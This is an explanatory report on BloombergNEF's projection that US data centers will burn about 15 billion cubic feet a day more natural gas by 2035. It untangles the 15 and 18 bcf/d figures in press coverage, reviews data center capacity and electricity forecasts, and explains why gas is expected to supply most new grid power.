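# The projection that US data centers could burn more natural gas than Germany and Japan combined by 2035

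## What the projection says and how to read it

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store data and run software for websites, banks, company email and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The computers and their cooling equipment need electricity day and night, and in the United States much of that electricity comes from power plants that burn natural gas.

In September 2026 BloombergNEF (BNEF), the energy research arm of the financial information company Bloomberg, projected that the US will burn 15 billion cubic feet a day (bcf/d) more natural gas to power data centers in 2035 than in 2025. Bloomberg ran the story on 14 September. Three days later the Russian trade site ServerNews published a detailed, freely available account, *Дата-центры США будут потреблять больше газа, чем большинство стран* ("US data centers will consume more gas than most countries",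 2026).

Other outlets reported about 18 bcf/d instead of 15 because they added the gas for power plants that developers are building beside data centers. They compared that total with the current gas use of Germany and Japan combined. The total appears in Oil & Gas Watch's *U.S. data centers could use more gas than Germany and Japan combined* (2026), a short item from a news service of the Environmental Integrity Project. Hale's *US data center natural gas consumption could surpass Germany and Japan combined* (2026) makes the same comparison in its headline.

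### Electricity for computers

AI needs more electricity than ordinary computing partly because of the specialised processors it uses. To train a model, a company runs thousands of them at once for weeks or months, and each can draw a kilowatt or more, about as much as a small electric heater. AI clusters (large groups of these processors wired together) also run continuously and close to their limits, according to Energy, Oil & Gas' *5 data center trends fueling US gas demand*, whereas an office's email servers do little work at night. In BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), AI training and inference (running a finished model for its users) account for more than half of expected US data center capacity.

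A data center's capacity is the most power it can draw at one moment, and a power plant's capacity is the most it can produce. Engineers measure both in gigawatts (GW). According to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025), a gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor and can supply around 750,000 US homes.

Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that drew one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Real data centers average less than their maximum power, and the ratio of the average to the maximum is called utilization. At 60% utilization, the same data center would use about 5.3 TWh a year. The term also applies to gas plants, for which Fortune (2026) gives an industry average of 60%.

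Fuel use depends on how much energy data centers consume, but news stories mostly quote capacity, and it is easy to confuse the two. BNEF expects the US to have 194 GW of data center capacity in 2035. Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer* says data centers will use 20% of US power by then, "amounting to about 194 gigawatts", which equates a share of power use with a capacity figure. Data centers would use 194 GW on average only if all of them ran at their maximum all year, and assuming that would inflate a forecast of gas demand.

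### From gas to electricity

In a gas turbine, a compressor pushes air into a chamber where gas burns, and the hot exhaust spins blades that turn a generator. A simple-cycle plant lets the remaining heat escape. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine, so the same amount of fuel produces more electricity.

The usual measure of the difference is the heat rate, the fuel energy a plant burns per kilowatt-hour of electricity. US engineers state it in British thermal units (Btu), and a lower rate means a more efficient plant. One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so a plant with a heat rate of 6,824 turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity. The best combined-cycle plants do somewhat better. Simple-cycle plants commonly need 9,000 Btu or more, so two forecasters who agree on the electricity can still differ by about a third on the gas if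 they assume different types of plant.

BNEF gives gas volumes in billion cubic feet per day (bcf/d), and 1 bcf/d is about 10.3 billion cubic metres a year. The International Gas Union (IGU, 2026) puts world demand in 2025 at a record 4,202 billion cubic metres, or a little over 400 bcf/d. BNEF's 15 bcf/d would be between 3% and 4% of that. Burned in power plants with a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh, 1 bcf/d keeps about 6 GW of generation running day and night, enough for about 4.5 million US homes.

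Most data centers take their power from the public electricity network, and BNEF calls these grid-connected. A developer who cannot get a connection soon enough may build a gas plant next door to power the data center directly. This is called on-site gas, or behind-the-meter generation. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes the practice to delays in grid connection and to the "huge financial rewards" of switching on early. Developers are buying engines and fuel cells as well as turbines, according to *Gas Is Letting Data Centers Grow Beyond the Grid*, an episode of BloombergNEF's podcast. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that 2 GW of on-site gas was running worldwide, against about 114 GW planned.

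Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is gas chilled until it turns liquid so that ships can carry it. EnergyNow (2025) reported that US plants produced 12 bcf/d of LNG at the end of 2024, with a forecast of 27 bcf/d for 2028. The growth that BNEF expects from data centers exceeds that 2024 figure. Henry Hub is a pipeline junction in Louisiana whose price is the benchmark for US gas. That price stayed between $2 and $4 per million Btu for most of the past decade, according to *Wood Mackenzie* (2026), World Oil's account of a consultancy's price forecast. At $3 per million Btu, a billion cubic feet of gas costs a little over $3 million.

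### BNEF's figures

ServerNews reports that BNEF's projection of 15 bcf/d already assumes many data center projects will never be completed. Developers announce far more than they finish, so counting every announced project would give a much higher number. BNEF also tracks proposals for on-site gas plants, which totaled 165 GW in the US by November 2026. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) rightly warns against reading that figure as a prediction of what will be built.

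Even after that discount, the new projection is more than twice the 6.9 bcf/d that BNEF projected in December 2025. Between the two projections, BNEF raised its forecast of US data center capacity in 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW. Utility Dive (2026) reported that installed capacity had passed 47 GW by the end of 2025, so the capacity still to be added rose from roughly 59 GW to 147 GW, a factor of about 2.5. The gas figure rose by a factor of 2.2, so the additional data centers would be enough to explain the increase without any change in BNEF's view of gas.

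According to ServerNews, BNEF expects gas to supply 69% of the energy that grid-connected data centers need, compared with about two-fifths of US electricity today. The article cites plentiful and fairly cheap American gas, and the ability of gas plants to adjust their output as a data center's needs change over the day. The 69% does not apply to a data center with its own gas plant, which may run on gas alone.

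BNEF attaches a wide margin of error to these projections, in both directions, but ServerNews gives no range. Readers of the press accounts can't tell whether a forecast of 15 could plausibly be 12 or 18, for example, or as far off as 7 or 25.

### Growth, total use and the two eighteens

Within three days of the Bloomberg story, the number 15 was in circulation with two meanings, and so was the number 18.

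| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 15 bcf/d | Growth in gas burned for data centers, 2025 to 2035 | ServerNews; headline of Tom's Hardware |
| 15 bcf/d | Total gas burned for data centers in 2035 | Text of Tom's Hardware |
| About 18 bcf/d | The 15 plus 2.9 to 3.4 for on-site gas | Oil & Gas Watch |
| About 18 bcf/d | Growth in gas burned by the whole US power sector, 2025 to 2035 | ServerNews |

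Tom's Hardware writes in its headline that consumption is growing "by 15 billion cubic feet per day" (bcf/d), but in its first paragraphs that data centers are using "up to 15 billion cubic feet per day". Both can be right only if data centers burn no gas now. The International Energy Agency put the world's data centers at 415 TWh in 2024, with 45% of that, or about 187 TWh, in the US, according to Petroleum Economist's *Energy's electric shock* (2025). If gas supplied two-fifths of the US share, from plants with an average heat rate of 7,500 Btu per kWh, American data centers already accounted for about 1.5 bcf/d. Growth of 15 bcf/d would then bring the total to about 16.5 bcf/d. Reading the 15 as a total therefore understates BNEF's projection by about a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty of the forecast itself.

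Ranking data centers against countries involves the same confusion. ServerNews notes that 15 bcf/d exceeds the current gas use of every country except Russia, China, the US and Iran, and Tom's Hardware accordingly ranks data centers fifth in the world. Both compare ten years of growth in data centers' gas use with a country's entire consumption. This is a fair way to convey size, but it doesn't rank consumers in 2035 because it omits the gas data centers burn now and assumes every country's use stays the same.

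The comparison with Germany and Japan is based only on the larger figure, 18 bcf/d. Oil & Gas Watch gets it by adding 15 bcf/d for grid-connected data centers and 2.9 to 3.4 bcf/d for new plants that supply data centers directly, which gives 17.9 to 18.4. The sum is sound only if the 15 excludes on-site plants, as it does in Oil & Gas Watch's description. ServerNews describes the 15 more loosely, as growth in the gas burned to generate electricity for data centers, without saying how the electricity reaches them. The 15 might then already include some on-site gas, which the sum would count twice. The narrower description is more likely to be right, because it is specific and because the 69% share that accompanies the 15 in ServerNews also refers to grid-connected sites. But Oil & Gas Watch got that description from another outlet's coverage.

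The same item calls 18 bcf/d "nearly double" BNEF's previous prediction. It is 2.6 times 6.9. The doubling belongs to the 15, and seems to have stayed attached to the story when the number changed. (The December forecast may have had an on-site part of its own, which would rescue the phrase, but no outlet reports one.)

The other 18 is the expected increase in gas burned by all US power plants, which supply homes, factories and shops as well as data centers. According to ServerNews, BNEF expects these plants to burn about 54 bcf/d in 2035, 18 more than in 2025. ServerNews prints this increase alongside the 15 without explaining how the two figures are related, and Oil & Gas Watch does not mention the increase, so the match between the two 18s may be a coincidence.

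The implication of the match depends on whether BNEF counts on-site plants as part of the power sector. If it doesn't, grid-connected data centers would account for 15 of the 18 bcf/d of growth, and all other electricity users for the remaining 3. If it does, data centers would account for practically the whole increase, and the gas burned for everyone else would stay flat for a decade. Oil & Gas Watch's wording favours the first reading, since it assigns the 15 bcf/d to the power sector and treats on-site plants as bypassing the grid. The difference matters because the second reading implies a strong forecast about the rest of the American economy, which none of the coverage discusses.

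### What BNEF has published itself

The full BNEF report behind the September story is for paying clients, and none of the public accounts gives its title or authors. Henry Eaton, a gas market analyst at the firm, has discussed the subject in another podcast episode, BloombergNEF's *Data Centers Could Supercharge US Gas Demand*, but nothing links Eaton by name to the new projection.

BloombergNEF has published more detail on the electricity side of the forecast than on the gas side. Its website gives the 194 GW figure and estimates that developers must build 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 if grid connections do not speed up. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects that data centers worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, almost four times as much as now. Its *Global Gas and LNG Outlook* (2026) names data centers and LNG exports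 as the two pressures that could push the US gas market into deficit as early as 2028, but does not give a volume for the data centers' part.

Every bcf/d figure for data centers therefore comes from the press, including the 15 and the 6.9, as do the 69% and the power sector's 18 and 54. ServerNews took them from Bloomberg's news story and gives the volumes in cubic metres. Its main figure of 424.75 million a day and its December figure of 195.38 million convert almost exactly to 15.0 and 6.9 bcf/d, as expected if a journalist had simply converted BNEF's round numbers, which is somewhat reassuring. Bloomberg also owns BNEF, so its reporters had access to the report.

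The figure of 2.9 to 3.4 bcf/d for on-site gas is less well sourced. Oil & Gas Watch attributes the combined 18 bcf/d to BNEF, but the breakdown comes from the other outlet, and ServerNews, which drew directly on the Bloomberg story, reports neither the on-site range nor the sum. The total of 18 bcf/d for data centers depends on that range, and so does the comparison with Germany and Japan.

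## How much electricity US data centers are expected to use

BNEF's gas projection depends on how many data centers companies build and how heavily they use them. Its current forecast of US data center capacity, published on 21 July 2026, eight weeks before the gas story, expects growth from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, or 14 to 15 GW a year. BNEF says the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of data center demand in a year. Ten years at that pace would leave 47 GW of the growth unconnected, close to the 48 GW of on-site gas that BNEF thinks developers would need in that case.

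### From a list of projects to 194 GW

BNEF starts with a list of the data center projects that developers have announced in the US. For any future year, it estimates what share of these projects will be running, which depends on how long projects take to complete and how many fail.

BNEF classes Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon Web Services as hyperscalers, and finds that they take 5.3 years to develop a data center, while other developers take 8.4. Nearly all of the difference comes before construction, when hyperscalers spend 3 years securing land, permits and a power supply and other developers spend 5.7. Construction takes both groups between two and three years. A hyperscaler that began planning a site in mid-2026 would open it in late 2031, and another developer would open it at the end of 2034. Both sites would open too late to count towards the 2030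 forecast, but would count towards the one for 2035.

BNEF then lowers its estimate to account for projects that won't be built. Latitude Media reported that the firm uses historic build rates to estimate how many will be completed. Mark Daly, BNEF's head of technology and innovation, who co-wrote the forecast, acknowledged to the outlet that this could be "too generous" because labor and equipment are scarce, grid connections are slow and data centers are unpopular.

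BNEF's latest revision gives some idea of how generous its forecast is. Between December 2025 and July 2026, its list of projects grew by 101 GW, and it raised its forecast for 2035 by 88 GW. If it expected half of the new projects to fail, they would have added only about 50 GW. Utility Dive reported that installed capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than BNEF had forecast, which accounts for another 6 or 7 GW. BNEF also finds that developers are getting faster, which would bring forward some older projects it had expected after 2035. Unless that effect is very large, BNEF seems to be counting on most of the newly announced capacity.

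There are reasons to doubt that so much will be built. When the utility Ohio Power began asking large customers for financial commitments, its list of prospective demand shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" one project in several neighboring jurisdictions, so more than one utility counts it. BloombergNEF's own list probably has less double counting because the firm tracks individual projects nationwide, but a project counted only once can still be speculative.

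### Two revisions in fifteen months

BNEF's forecast for 2035 is now 2.5 times the 78 GW it projected in April 2025. The firm also raised its 2030 forecast by 52% in July 2026 and, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Data Centers May Need Even More Power*, by 21% in December. Working backwards from 118 GW gives the earlier figures for 2030.

| Date of BNEF's forecast | Capacity in 2030 | Capacity in 2035 | Growth from 2030 to 2035 |
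|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 64 GW | 78 GW | about 14 GW |
| December 2025 | about 78 GW | 106 GW | about 28 GW |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW | 76 GW |

The April forecast was deliberately cautious. In *Power for AI*, Kou and Limandibhratha explained that BNEF doubted how quickly developers could obtain land, power and permits, though it did not doubt the market for AI. They put the typical development time at about seven years.

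The December increase came mainly from early-stage projects. BloombergNEF had added nearly 150 projects to its list within a year, and nearly a quarter of them exceeded 500 megawatts (half a gigawatt), more than double the previous year's share, according to its *AI and the Power Grid*. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* called the 106 GW forecast "pretty conservative" compared with estimates from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and others, while Utility Dive called it one of the more aggressive to date.

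Projects had grown further by July, when BNEF analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha told Utility Dive that a 1 GW project had seemed large a year earlier. She said BNEF's list now included over 70 projects of at least that size, some as large as 10 GW. A 10 GW campus equals a fifth of all US data center capacity at the end of 2025, so a few developers' decisions can now change the national forecast.

The last column of the table matters most for gas. BNEF's forecast for 2030 has nearly doubled since April 2025, but the growth it expects from 2030 to 2035 has increased more than fivefold. The gas projection for 2035 depends heavily on those five years, for which there is the least evidence. Sarah Smith, who studies data center energy use at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says in a presentation, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025), that forecasters looking three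 or four years ahead can use chip orders and buildings under construction, but that longer forecasts are much more speculative.

BNEF's recent forecasts, however, have been too low. Almost every region of the country ended 2025 with more data center capacity than the firm had expected. The largest gap was in Texas, where the main grid had 8.9 GW, compared with a forecast of 7.4 GW.

### Builders without a record

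Of the 100 largest data center projects in the US, 52 belong to companies that have never built a data center, and those total 87 GW. Experienced developers are also attempting much bigger sites than before. BNEF divides the size of each large project by the size of the biggest one its developer has previously delivered, and the median ratio rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025.

This weakens the case for using historic build rates. Those rates come from a period when projects were smaller, and until recently a few rich companies owned much of the industry. Kou and Limandibhratha put the four hyperscalers' share of US capacity at 42%. In the July forecast, hyperscalers have 57 GW in 2035 and other developers have 138 GW, or about 70% of the total. (The two figures add up to 195 because of rounding.) BNEF therefore expects most of the growth to come from the other developers, who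 are slower and include the newcomers.

BNEF says that inexperience may not lead to cancellations but does make projects harder to carry out. A data center delayed from 2034 to 2036 burns no gas in 2035, so a long delay can affect a 2035 forecast as much as a cancellation. If BNEF had counted all 87 GW and developers failed to open half of it in time, about 30% of the new capacity in its forecast would be missing in 2035. That is an upper limit for this case, because BNEF will already have discounted some of these projects. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that close to half of the data centers planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation, and that some buyers of high-power transformers must wait five years.

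### What AI chip sales imply

In July BNEF also published a scenario based on forecast sales of AI chips instead of building projects. It took the forecast from Bloomberg Intelligence, another research arm of Bloomberg, and worked out how much data center capacity those chips would need. If nothing else limited construction, the world would add up to 325 GW between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the US. BNEF's base forecast for the US is 63 GW lower by 2033, which the firm attributes to energy constraints.

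Utility Dive presents the chip scenario's 207 GW as total US demand in 2033, but BloombergNEF describes it as capacity added since 2023. BloombergNEF's description makes more sense. The chip scenario is 63 GW above the base forecast, which puts the base forecast at 144 GW. If that were the total for 2033, the US would have to build 50 GW in the next two years to reach 194 GW in 2035. The real gap is also wider than 63 GW, because the chip scenario covers only AI servers, while the base forecast also includes other data center work.

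BNEF lists several ways the gap could close. Owners might replace their chips sooner, so that fewer are running at once. They might also install more chips abroad or buy fewer, or developers might build data centers and power supplies at an unprecedented rate. Only that last possibility would raise US electricity use above the base forecast, so the 207 GW is better read as an upper limit on AI's demand than as a second forecast.

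BNEF now finds that manufacturers are on course to make more than enough chips, with the US hosting 64% of them in 2033, measured by their power demand. This addresses an objection from July 2025, when the consultancy London Economics International argued that projections of US data center demand for 2030 were unrealistic because they would require 90% of the world's chip supply. Supply is tighter in the short term. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency reports a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027.

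### From capacity to consumption

If 194 GW of data centers ran at full power all year, they would use 1,700 TWh, about two-fifths of the electricity the US used in 2025. But BNEF assumes they will run well below full power on average.

In April 2025, BNEF forecast that US data center capacity would rise from almost 35 GW in 2024 to 78 GW in 2035, and average demand from 16 to 49 GW, which implies that utilization would rise from 46% to 63%. In December, BNEF raised those rates to 59% and 69%, according to TechCrunch's *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035* (2025). Utilization rises because AI data centers, which run closer to their limits than others, make up a growing share of capacity.

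The public figures for July 2026 are data centers' shares of national electricity use: 5.9% now, around 12% in 2030 and about 20% in 2035. Americans used 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to the government count in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*, and 5.9% of that is about 248 TWh, or 28 GW on average. Dividing this average by 47 GW of capacity gives a utilization of 60%, in line with December's figure. Actual utilization is probably a little higher, since data centers that opened late in 2025 had little time to use electricity that year.

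BNEF's forecast that data centers will use a fifth of US electricity in 2035 probably amounts to between 990 and 1,170 TWh, or 740 to 925 TWh more than in 2025. The amount depends on total US electricity use that year, and two cases are plausible. If all other customers use as much as they do now, data centers would need about 990 TWh to make up 20% of the total, and their utilization would be 58%. If utilization instead reaches the 69% in the December forecast, data centers would use about 1,170 TWh, and everyone else's use would have to grow by 1.7% a year for this to be 20%.

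BNEF's forecast of worldwide data center electricity use in 2035 almost doubled, from 1,200 TWh in the April 2025 edition to 2,354 TWh in the November 2026 edition. As a rough check, if the US kept its present share of about 45%, it would use around 1,060 TWh, well within the range.

Higher utilization is not a safe assumption, although there is good evidence for it in AI. *数据中心用电量预计2035年翻四倍* ("Data center electricity use expected to quadruple by 2035"; 钟, 2026) reports that data centers worldwide would need another 1,935 TWh by 2033 if AI grows aggressively, which implies 68% utilization of the chip scenario's 325 GW. But *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory model in which training servers work at 80% of their computing capability in 2030 and inference servers at only 20%, because people's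 requests come and go. When the researchers raised the inference figure to 30% and assumed that idle servers draw more power, electricity use in 2030 rose by a fifth with no additional buildings, an increase that a capacity forecast would not show.

The expected share also varies widely by region. BNEF expects data centers in 2035 to use 34% of the electricity on the PJM Interconnection grid, which covers 13 states including Virginia, and 22% on the main Texas grid.

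### Other forecasts of electricity use

EPRI, a nonprofit research institute for the electricity industry, counts projects as BNEF does, but it publishes its assumptions about how many will be completed. In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The middle scenario includes everything under construction, three-quarters of advanced plans and a tenth of early ones. The high scenario includes all advanced plans and 30% of early ones. Under these assumptions, data centers would use 9%, 13% or 17% of US electricity in 2030.

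Smith and colleagues use market researchers' shipment figures to estimate how many servers and AI chips will be in use each year. They multiply that number by the power each draws, then add cooling and other overheads. The IEA uses a broadly similar method. Counting equipment avoids the problem of phantom projects, but it has other uncertainties. For example, the data do not show how many of the custom AI chips that American companies design end up abroad, so Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the US in their main case.

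Electric utilities forecast demand in their own territories, partly from customers' requests for connections. Carter, King and colleagues (2026) at Rhodium Group, a research firm, warn in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* that these requests lead to overestimates. They model a baseline and a faster path without trying to settle which is right. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) includes a survey of utilities' forecasts and a lower forecast from the company's own energy analysts. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives a capacity forecast from 451 Research, another of the company's teams.

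The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, makes the longest-range projections. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) reproduces those for servers in 2050.

In the table, an asterisk marks a figure calculated from the forecaster's other numbers. BNEF's figure for 2030 assumes 60% to 65% utilization. The IEA's figure is an estimate of US data center use in 2025 plus growth of about 210 TWh over five years, which comes from the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

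| Forecaster | Published | End year | Data center electricity | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2026 | 2030 | about 430 TWh* | about 9%* |
| EPRI | February 2026 | 2030 | 380–790 TWh | 9–17% |
| Smith and colleagues (Berkeley) | June 2026 | 2030 | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | 2030 | about 620–670 TWh* | about 12% |
| Carter and colleagues (Rhodium) | April 2026 | 2030 | not given | 10%, or 14% on the faster path |
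| S&P Global (451 Research) | April 2026 | 2030 | 183 GW of capacity | not given |
| Carter and colleagues (Rhodium) | April 2026 | 2035 | not given | 12%, or 18% on the faster path |
| S&P Global (energy analysts) | August 2026 | 2035 | about 700 TWh (400 to over 1,000) | not given |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | 2035 | about 990–1,170 TWh* | about 20% |
| Utilities, surveyed by S&P Global | March 2026 | 2035 | about 1,350 TWh | not given |
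| EIA, in OK Energy Today | 2026 | 2050 | 446–818 TWh, servers only | not given |

BNEF and the Berkeley researchers forecast almost exactly the same electricity consumption for 2030, though BNEF counts projects and the Berkeley researchers count machines. The Berkeley capacity figure is 25% higher, at 148 GW compared with BNEF's 118 GW. It measures the grid connection that data centers would need, including spare capacity for safety, and the researchers assume that data centers use only half of it on average.

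Different definitions also explain part of the gap between BNEF and S&P's 451 Research. 451 Research includes cryptocurrency mining, and its count of 64 GW for the end of 2025 is already 37% above BNEF's. Its forecast is harder to reconcile with the one from S&P's energy analysts. At 60% utilization, the 183 GW that 451 Research expects in 2030 would consume about 960 TWh that year, well over the 700 TWh that the energy analysts expect in 2035. The energy analysts put current use at around 100 TWh, about half the Berkeley estimate for 2024, so they may be counting a narrower group of data centers.

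Forecasts that track project announcements depend most on when they were made. BNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52% in seven months, and EPRI's range is about 60% above its 2024 estimates, which EPRI attributes mainly to the surge in projects. Utilities' forecasts for 2035 rose from about 400 TWh in a February 2024 survey to 1,350 TWh two years later. By contrast, the Berkeley researchers' new estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the range they published in 2024. Equipment makers' plans had changed much less than developers' plans.

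At least some of the difference between the Berkeley researchers' 649 TWh and the IEA's lower projection from early 2025 comes from method, so newer data would not remove it. The researchers attribute the difference to assumptions about chip shipments. But when the IEA updated its work in April 2026, it left its central projection for the world nearly unchanged, because shortages of chips, grid equipment and connections made faster growth less likely before 2030. The Berkeley model leaves out changes in grid capacity and supply chains.

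The EIA's range is even further from BNEF's, with its highest case for 2050 below BNEF's base forecast for 2035. Counting cooling and networking equipment as well as servers could bring the two amounts close together, but the EIA's would still be for a date 15 years later. The low end comes from cases that the EIA does not offer as predictions. Its base case assumes that the laws in force in December 2025 don't change, and Utility Dive notes that the agency warns against treating this case as the most likely outcome.

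BNEF's analysts describe their base forecast as relatively conservative, in the middle of other firms' estimates. That is fair for 2030 but much less so for 2035. BNEF's 2035 forecast of 20% of US electricity is higher than Rhodium's faster path, and 990 to 1,170 TWh is around the top of the range from S&P's energy analysts. Only the utilities' forecasts are clearly higher, and they include connection requests, which tend to exaggerate demand. Forecasts from EPRI and the Berkeley researchers support BNEF's 2030 figure but end that year. EPRI says later growth will probably depend on projects that nobody has announced yet.

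## Why gas plants are expected to supply most of the grid's share

ServerNews does not say how BNEF calculated the 69% gas share for grid-connected data centers. Gas now supplies two-fifths of US electricity, and most of the gap between the two figures probably comes from how a power grid meets demand from a new customer.

### How a grid meets a new load

Grid operators must match supply to demand from second to second, and they call on power plants roughly in order of what each costs to run for another hour. Wind and solar farms come first because they need no fuel. Nuclear plants run almost all the time because their fuel is cheap and their output is hard to change. Gas and coal plants fill most of the remaining need. When a data center switches on at midnight, solar farms are producing nothing, wind farms are usually producing all they can and reactors are at full power, so the extra electricity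 comes mainly from gas or coal plants with spare capacity.

American gas plants have a lot to spare. The US has about 565 GW of them, according to International Business Times UK's *A Close Look Behind the Boom in Gas-Fired Power Projects*, which takes the figure from Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks fossil fuel projects. BNEF's numbers imply that US power plants burned about 36 bcf/d in 2025. At a heat rate of 7,500 Btu per kWh, that would generate some 1,800 TWh, or 207 GW on average, so the fleet ran at about 37% of its capacity. (The 60% that Fortune gives as an industry average is closer to what combined-cycle plants achieve. The fleet also includes many simple-cycle plants that run only when demand is high.)

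BNEF expects US data centers to draw 120 GW on average in 2035 (Kaufman, Wade and colleagues, 2026, *Clean Energy Is Poised to Set New Records in the US*). That is about 1,050 TWh over the year, some 800 TWh more than now. If owners raised the capacity factor of existing gas plants by ten percentage points, the plants would generate nearly 500 TWh more a year, which could in principle supply more than half of the increase.

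Existing power plants can't meet the added demand at every hour. On a hot summer evening, most of them are already running, and a data center draws about as much power then as at midnight. Utilities therefore have to build new plants or keep old ones open for the few hundred hours a year when supply is tight. Once a new combined-cycle plant is built, it usually runs on ordinary days too, because it burns less fuel than older plants to produce the same amount of electricity.

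### What the 69% means

Suppose a region uses 10 GW, with 4 GW from nuclear plants, 2 GW from wind and 4 GW (40%) from gas. A 1 GW data center opens, and the gas plants increase their output to 5 GW. Gas now supplies 45% of the region's electricity, but it supplied 100% of the added electricity. The 100% figure is the one needed to estimate how much more gas the region will burn because of the data center.

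Over ten years, gas supplies less than 100% of the added power, because higher demand also leads developers to build more wind and solar farms. BNEF's 69% is probably a share of this kind, because it is too high to be gas's average share of US power. BNEF expects US power plants to burn 54 bcf/d in 2035, enough to generate about 2,700 TWh. If the data centers' 1,050 TWh is a fifth of national use, the total is around 5,250 TWh, and gas supplies just over half of it. Data centers cluster in places that use more gas than average, such as Texas, but that alone is unlikely to raise the share from about 50% to 69%.

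In April 2025, Latitude Media reported an earlier BNEF estimate that fossil fuels would provide 64% of the additional generation for data centers worldwide by 2035, but only 44% of the additional capacity. Renewables and storage would make up the other 56% of capacity. At those shares, each gigawatt of fossil-fuel plant would generate about 2.3 times as much electricity as each gigawatt of renewables and storage. That is reasonable, since solar farms stop at night and batteries only store electricity generated elsewhere. The estimate covered the whole world and included coal, so it doesn't directly confirm a US figure for gas alone.

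The estimate also included existing plants whose owners would delay or cancel their closure. These made up a third of the gas capacity and most of the coal capacity. Gas can therefore supply a high share of the grid's power even if most new construction is solar farms and batteries. This can also happen when a technology company buys enough solar power to match its annual consumption, because its data centers still draw on the grid at night.

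### The alternatives for round-the-clock power

The costs below are approximate and leave out tax credits. The gas and nuclear costs assume that the owner must recover a tenth of the construction cost each year.

| Source | Cost per kWh | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combined-cycle gas | 5.5 to 7 cents | Five years or more for a new order | Turbine supply |
| Existing coal plants kept open | Fuel, staff and repairs only | None | Age and a limited number of plants |
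| Solar and wind with batteries | 4 to 8 cents for solar, plus batteries | One to two years of construction | Permits, grid connections and lost tax credits |
| New nuclear | About 20 cents, based on the last US project | Ten years or more | Construction cost |

By 2025, US developers were quoting $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt for a new combined-cycle plant, about double the price a few years earlier. At $2,500, construction adds 4.8 cents to each kilowatt-hour if the plant runs at 60% utilization, but 3.4 cents at 85%. Gas at $3 per million Btu adds another 2.1 cents. A customer that needs power day and night lowers the cost per kilowatt-hour by keeping the plant running more of the time.

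Keeping a coal plant open is the fastest option because the plant already exists. US owners retired 112 GW of coal capacity over the past decade, or about 11 GW a year, according to Carbon Brief's *How US renewable energy growth persists despite federal policy uncertainty*. In 2025 they retired less than 1 GW, the least since 2009, according to federal data analyzed in Taylor and Reolfi's *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (2026). Plant owners cited growing demand and worries about reliability, and the Trump administration has issued emergency orders to keep some coal plants available. Coal plants that stay open can reduce gas's share by generating electricity that gas plants would otherwise have to supply.

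Solar is often the cheapest of the four per kilowatt-hour. Deloitte's *Renewable Energy Industry Outlook* says that solar farms whose panels don't follow the sun already cost less than combined-cycle gas in many regions without tax credits. It also estimates that losing the credits could raise costs by 36% to 55% for solar and 32% to 63% for onshore wind. Under a 2025 law, wind and solar developers had to start construction by July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027 to qualify for the credits.

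Solar panels can't supply power around the clock. A solar farm in a good location averages about a quarter of its capacity, so a developer who wanted a steady gigawatt from solar alone would need at least 4 GW of panels, batteries that could deliver a gigawatt for roughly 16 hours, and extra panels and batteries for cloudy weeks. Battery costs have halved in five years, according to Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026). That makes such a project more realistic than it was, but it is still expensive.

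Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* argues against the belief that only "firm" plants, which can run at any hour, can meet data centers' needs. A data center on the grid draws on thousands of plants at once, and AI computing varies more than planners often assume. Utilities could therefore combine sources instead of matching each new data center with a new gas plant. This is a good argument against building so many gas plants, but a weaker one against BNEF's forecast of how much gas they will burn. Even in a grid that combines sources, gas plants supply much of the power when wind and solar output is low, unless utilities add a great deal of storage.

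BNEF analyst Katrina White said in Bloomberg's *Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power* (2026) that wind, solar and batteries are quicker to build than gas plants. White listed tariffs, permits, long waits for grid connections and the lost incentives among the obstacles to clean power. White also said some of the federal red tape may be illegal but delays projects anyway. Taylor and Reolfi give examples, including a block on permits for clean power on federal land and a ban on imports of solar inverters, which convert a panel's output into the alternating current the grid uses.

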